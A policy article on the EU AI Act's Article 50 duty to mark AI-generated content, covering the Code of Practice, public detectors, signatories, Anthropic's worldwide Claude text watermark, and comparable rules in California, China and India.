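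A good watermark remover leaves the picture looking the same, so its seller could argue that the exemption for insubstantial changes to the input applies and that the output needs no new mark. A regulator could reply that the hidden signal was part of the input, or that removing it defeats the purpose of the law. The guidelines don't address this case.

### Dates and fines

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, gave them the extra time, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). The duty now applies to both old and new systems. Providers don't have to mark content generated before August, and an image that an older system made in November may also lawfully have no mark.

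The guidelines arrived almost as late. In *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission said they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. By 5 November, the official page carried the translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

A provider that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. Small and medium-sized companies face whichever limit is lower, so one with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the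 system and the general-purpose model behind it. Services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude therefore fall under the AI Office.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance. Six independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later judged it adequate. It adds no duties beyond those in the Act, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that sign it get more predictable supervision, and authorities may treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine.

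Signatories must use at least two layers of marking for most content: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than about 200 tokens. Signatories may also keep records or compact descriptions of their output to check suspicious items against, but these can't replace the marks.

Different changes destroy metadata and watermarks, so each can make up for the loss of the other. Plain text has no metadata to serve as a backup, even though its watermark is the easiest of the major kinds to lose by accident, through paraphrasing.

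In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues require an AI system that receives a marked file to keep any existing metadata it can recognise through an open standard, unless legitimate processing requires a change, but this rule doesn't mention watermarks. An image editor that copies a competitor's metadata but erases the competitor's pixel watermark could therefore satisfy this measure, and the Code doesn't require anyone to build a watermark-preserving editor such as SafeMark. The editor's provider must still mark its own output if the edit is substantial.

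Signatories must forbid users to intentionally remove or tamper with metadata, usually through their terms of use. They also may not sell or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" machine-readable marks, including watermarks. This second rule doesn't cover general-purpose editors, which erase marks but weren't built to do so. Both rules bind only signatories, and Article 50 itself doesn't ban removing marks.

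#### Public detectors

Every signatory has to offer a free detector for each kind of mark it uses, and must open it to the public if the public might see the content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users of an expensive detector, but journalists, researchers, regulators and several other groups always get free access. Users can download a signed result with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the file, which would help a newspaper or court show what the detector found and when.

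For plain text, a provider may restrict the detector to verified experts because the results are less reliable. This restriction should end when better text detectors become standard. It helps avoid false accusations but does little to prevent removal, as the tuned paraphrasers showed.

The tradeoff is harder for image detectors, because public access also helps people who remove watermarks. The Code encourages providers to limit the rate of queries, but this doesn't stop someone who regenerates an image once and checks it once.

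By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. They can route each query to other companies' detectors, add a public signpost that identifies the right detector, or build a shared service. Running every detector on an image would increase false positives. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, about 2% of unmarked images will trigger at least one of them. With a signpost, a user needs to run only the relevant detector, but if an edit erased the signpost, the user would have to run them all.

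#### Tests without a pass mark

Signatories have to test their marks before release and regularly afterwards. The tests cover ordinary changes, including compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing and repeated translation. Bontcheva and colleagues also require signatories to assess how well the marks withstand deliberate attacks, including removal and regeneration, but they set no minimum detection rate for ordinary changes or attacks.

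They set no maximum false-positive rate either. A company could call its error rate low whether it wrongly flags one unmarked image in a hundred or one in a million. Companies can use their own benchmarks until the AI Office endorses common ones, and they don't have to invite outside experts to test the marks, so results are hard to compare.

Paraphrasing is on the list of ordinary changes, but it usually defeated SynthID-Text in the test by Jovanović and colleagues. Companies that use this kind of watermark will therefore have to rely on the feasibility limit. Image providers can use existing technology to meet the corresponding duty for cropping and compression.

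The human-rights organisation WITNESS (2026) proposed that signatories publish summaries of their test results. The final Code instead has companies document how they comply and give these documents to authorities on a reasoned request. Outsiders will therefore still depend on voluntary publications and independent benchmarks to learn how often a mark survives.

### Who has signed

According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Deployers are organisations and professionals that use AI systems, and their section covers visible labels on deepfakes and some published text.

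The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, has also signed. In *WARP*, FLUX is one of the most destructive tools for regenerating images that carry other companies' marks.

Midjourney, Stability AI, xAI and DeepSeek were not on the list of signatories. They must still obey Article 50 if they offer generative systems in the EU, but they have to show compliance in another way. The European Commission expects companies that don't sign to compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

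Signatories have differed in which kinds of content they mark. Search Engine Journal reported that Google marked text from the Gemini app and website, while OpenAI's provenance page listed images and audio but not text. OpenAI began extending its provenance work to text in the EU in October.

### Claude's worldwide watermark

A European duty can change a product worldwide. In August 2026, Anthropic said it would watermark Claude's text everywhere because it didn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. A provider can't tell when it generates text whether someone will later publish that text in the EU.

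Anthropic announced its marking before most of it was in place. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 12 August that the company had already begun, but two days later Anthropic still described the watermark as a feature of future models. By December, Anthropic listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before the law took effect. The mark also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Supported files also get Content Credentials. Anthropic's approach follows the Code fairly directly, since it uses two kinds of mark and restricts the text detector to approved organisations.

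The main complaint is that Anthropic marks more than the law requires. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, argued that Claude marks text it has only proofread, although the law exempts grammar correction. She attributed this to a watermark in the model that marks full drafts and minor corrections alike.

She is right that the software stays on during proofreading, but a proofread email will rarely test positive, because the watermark can affect only the few words that Claude chooses. Suppose a model with a green-list watermark freely chose 30 words of a 1,000-word essay, all of them green. If half the vocabulary were green, the essay would have 15 more green words than expected by chance and a z-score of about 0.9, far below the usual threshold of 4. If the model wrote the whole essay and 75% of the words were green, the score would be about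 16. Claude's watermark uses a different score, but words the model didn't choose dilute it in the same way.

The complaint is stronger for translations and files. The guidelines exempt AI translation, but Claude's translations carry a full watermark. A Content Credential doesn't weaken when Claude contributes little, so a picture that Claude only converted to another format could carry the same kind of record as one it drew. Neither practice breaks the law, because an exemption from marking isn't a ban on it. The harm falls on people whose own work tests positive, especially if a teacher or employer treats the result as proof that Claude made it.

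Stan also pointed out that an article written entirely by AI can appear without a visible label. Deployers have to label AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The exception applies only to the publisher's visible label. Claude's hidden watermark should still be in the text unless the editor rewrote it heavily, so a fact-checker's detector may find a watermark in an article that has no label for readers.

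### Open models and private users

Article 50 has no general exemption for open-source systems. A company that offers an open image generator as a finished product must mark its output. Someone who publishes only a model's weights, without a complete system, doesn't have to, although the Commission encourages them to build marks in. The first company to turn those weights into a product becomes responsible for marking the output.

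This partly solves the problem of fine-tuning. If further training erases the mark in a model's weights, a company that offers the retrained model as a service has to add another, for example by watermarking each finished image. The company can't use the original model's mark as an excuse for unmarked output.

The law has much less effect on someone who runs an open model at home. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, and the Commission's examples include students who have AI write their homework and individuals who post deepfakes on social media. The company that made their AI system still has to mark its output, but Article 50 doesn't forbid these users to remove the mark. For open models, the Code asks signatories only to advise users in the documentation not to tamper with metadata.

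WITNESS proposed that developers of base models add marks during training, that people who fine-tune those models preserve the marks where feasible, and that model-sharing sites make sure the models they host keep or gain suitable marks. The final Code encourages marking in the model but doesn't impose these duties. They would also be hard to enforce with current methods, since ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of a text mark from the weights. A model-sharing site could check each new version, but it couldn't recall downloaded copies or see how people used them.

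An online platform that only carries other people's posts isn't a provider or deployer under Article 50, and the Commission merely encourages it to preserve marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and hidden marks can help them do that.

### California, China and India

Other governments have chosen different ways to make marks last. The table compares the main rules on hidden marks in the California AI Transparency Act of 2024 (as amended in 2025), China's 2025 labelling measures and India's February 2026 rules on synthetic content.

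| Place | Content covered | How durable the mark must be | Rules on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Images, audio, video and text | Robust, as far as technically feasible | No ban in Article 50; Code signatories may not offer removal tools |
| California | Images, audio and video | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible | From 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data |
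| China | Images, audio, video, text and virtual scenes | Metadata compulsory; watermarks encouraged | Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or supply tools for doing so |
| India | Realistic images, audio and video | Permanent metadata or another provenance method, as far as technically feasible | Services that create the content may not let users remove the marks |

California's act applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. The 2025 amendment moved its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Its durability standard sounds stricter than the EU's, but no known watermark is permanent against someone determined to remove it, so the standard's effect depends largely on how courts interpret the words about feasibility. The act doesn't cover text, where marks are least durable.

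California also goes further than the EU on changes to the model. A provider that licenses its system must require customers to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a customer has disabled it. From January 2027, sites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the required marks. These rules resemble the chain of duties that WITNESS wanted in Europe. They would make unmarked models harder to find, but they can't affect copies already on people's computers.

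China's measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, are the only ones of the four that directly ban individuals from removing marks. The ban covers malicious removal, so it shouldn't apply to someone whose photo app erases a mark by accident. Investigators would need evidence of intent, which a missing mark doesn't provide. The measures also require a hidden label in the file's metadata, but taking a screenshot is enough to lose it.

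Chinese platforms have to look for other signs of AI if that label is missing. They label a post as AI-generated if they find the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they find other traces of AI. The last step is the weakest, because detectors that look for traces of AI make more mistakes than those that look for a known watermark.

India's rules, which have applied since 20 February 2026, call for "permanent metadata" or another provenance method, which could be a watermark. Metadata is hard to make permanent because many ordinary apps discard it. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether a post is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. As in Europe, ordinary good-faith editing is exempt.

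A company that wants to obey all four sets of rules can add metadata and a watermark and offer a detector. None of the rules gives regulators a practical way to find everyone who privately runs an open model that doesn't mark its output. China's ban on removing labels applies to these users in principle, but only if the model added a label in the first place.

### What a missing mark can prove

None of these laws makes a missing mark proof that a person created something. The most that a negative result can do is make AI origin less likely. If a is the share of items that AI made, and c is the share of those AI items that the detector catches, then among items without a detected mark

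share made by AI = a(1 − c) / (1 − ac)

Suppose AI made 30% of the pictures on a website, and a detector never flags any of the others by mistake. If the detector catches half of the AI-generated pictures, about 18% of the pictures it doesn't flag are still AI-generated. That share falls to 4% if it catches 90% of them, but is 28% if it catches only 10%, barely below the original 30%.

The value of c depends on much more than how well the watermark performs in a laboratory. It falls when people use unmarked models, edit the content, or check it with the wrong company's detector. It could also be much lower for political deepfakes than for holiday pictures, because people who want to deceive have more reason to remove the mark. A negative result is therefore least informative for deceptive content, which is what worries regulators most.

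A missing mark is also weak evidence against a provider. The item might predate the duty, fall under an exemption or have lost its mark during editing. To check whether a provider complies, an authority would need to generate new content with the provider's system and test it before and after ordinary changes. The Code supports this by requiring signatories to give authorities access to their marking and detection tools on request.

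A detected mark has limits too, as the disputed labels on British politicians' photographs showed. *Provenance, Not Proof*, from the United Nations University, describes Anthropic's policy as narrower than the broad transparency milestone portrayed in much of the coverage. The European Commission also notes that a labelled image can still be illegal, for example because it infringes copyright.

### Why regulators and companies still use marks

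European regulators want marks mainly because people increasingly can't recognise AI content by looking at it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said "Transparency is how we protect trust" in a press release reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026). According to the guidelines, marks can also help people make informed decisions and reduce the risks of impersonation, fraud and manipulation.

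Marks can help with these aims even if they don't stop every forger. If large services mark all their output by default, platforms can label unedited content automatically, and journalists can check where a picture came from. The law is most likely to work in this ordinary case, where nobody has tried to hide the content's origin.

Anthropic says it marks Claude's text to comply with the law, and signing the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate. Google signed on 24 July but was concerned that adding more rules while the technology is still developing could harm Europe's competitiveness, according to Search Engine Journal. Smaller providers can meet their duty with another company's marks, so companies that have already invested in watermarking may also benefit from selling or sharing it.

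The duty can become stricter without a new law, because what counts as feasible changes with the technology. If a text watermark that reliably survives paraphrasing becomes standard, providers will no longer be able to justify using one that doesn't. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says the AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years. Common benchmarks would let the Office replace the Code's general wording with detection rates that companies have to meet.
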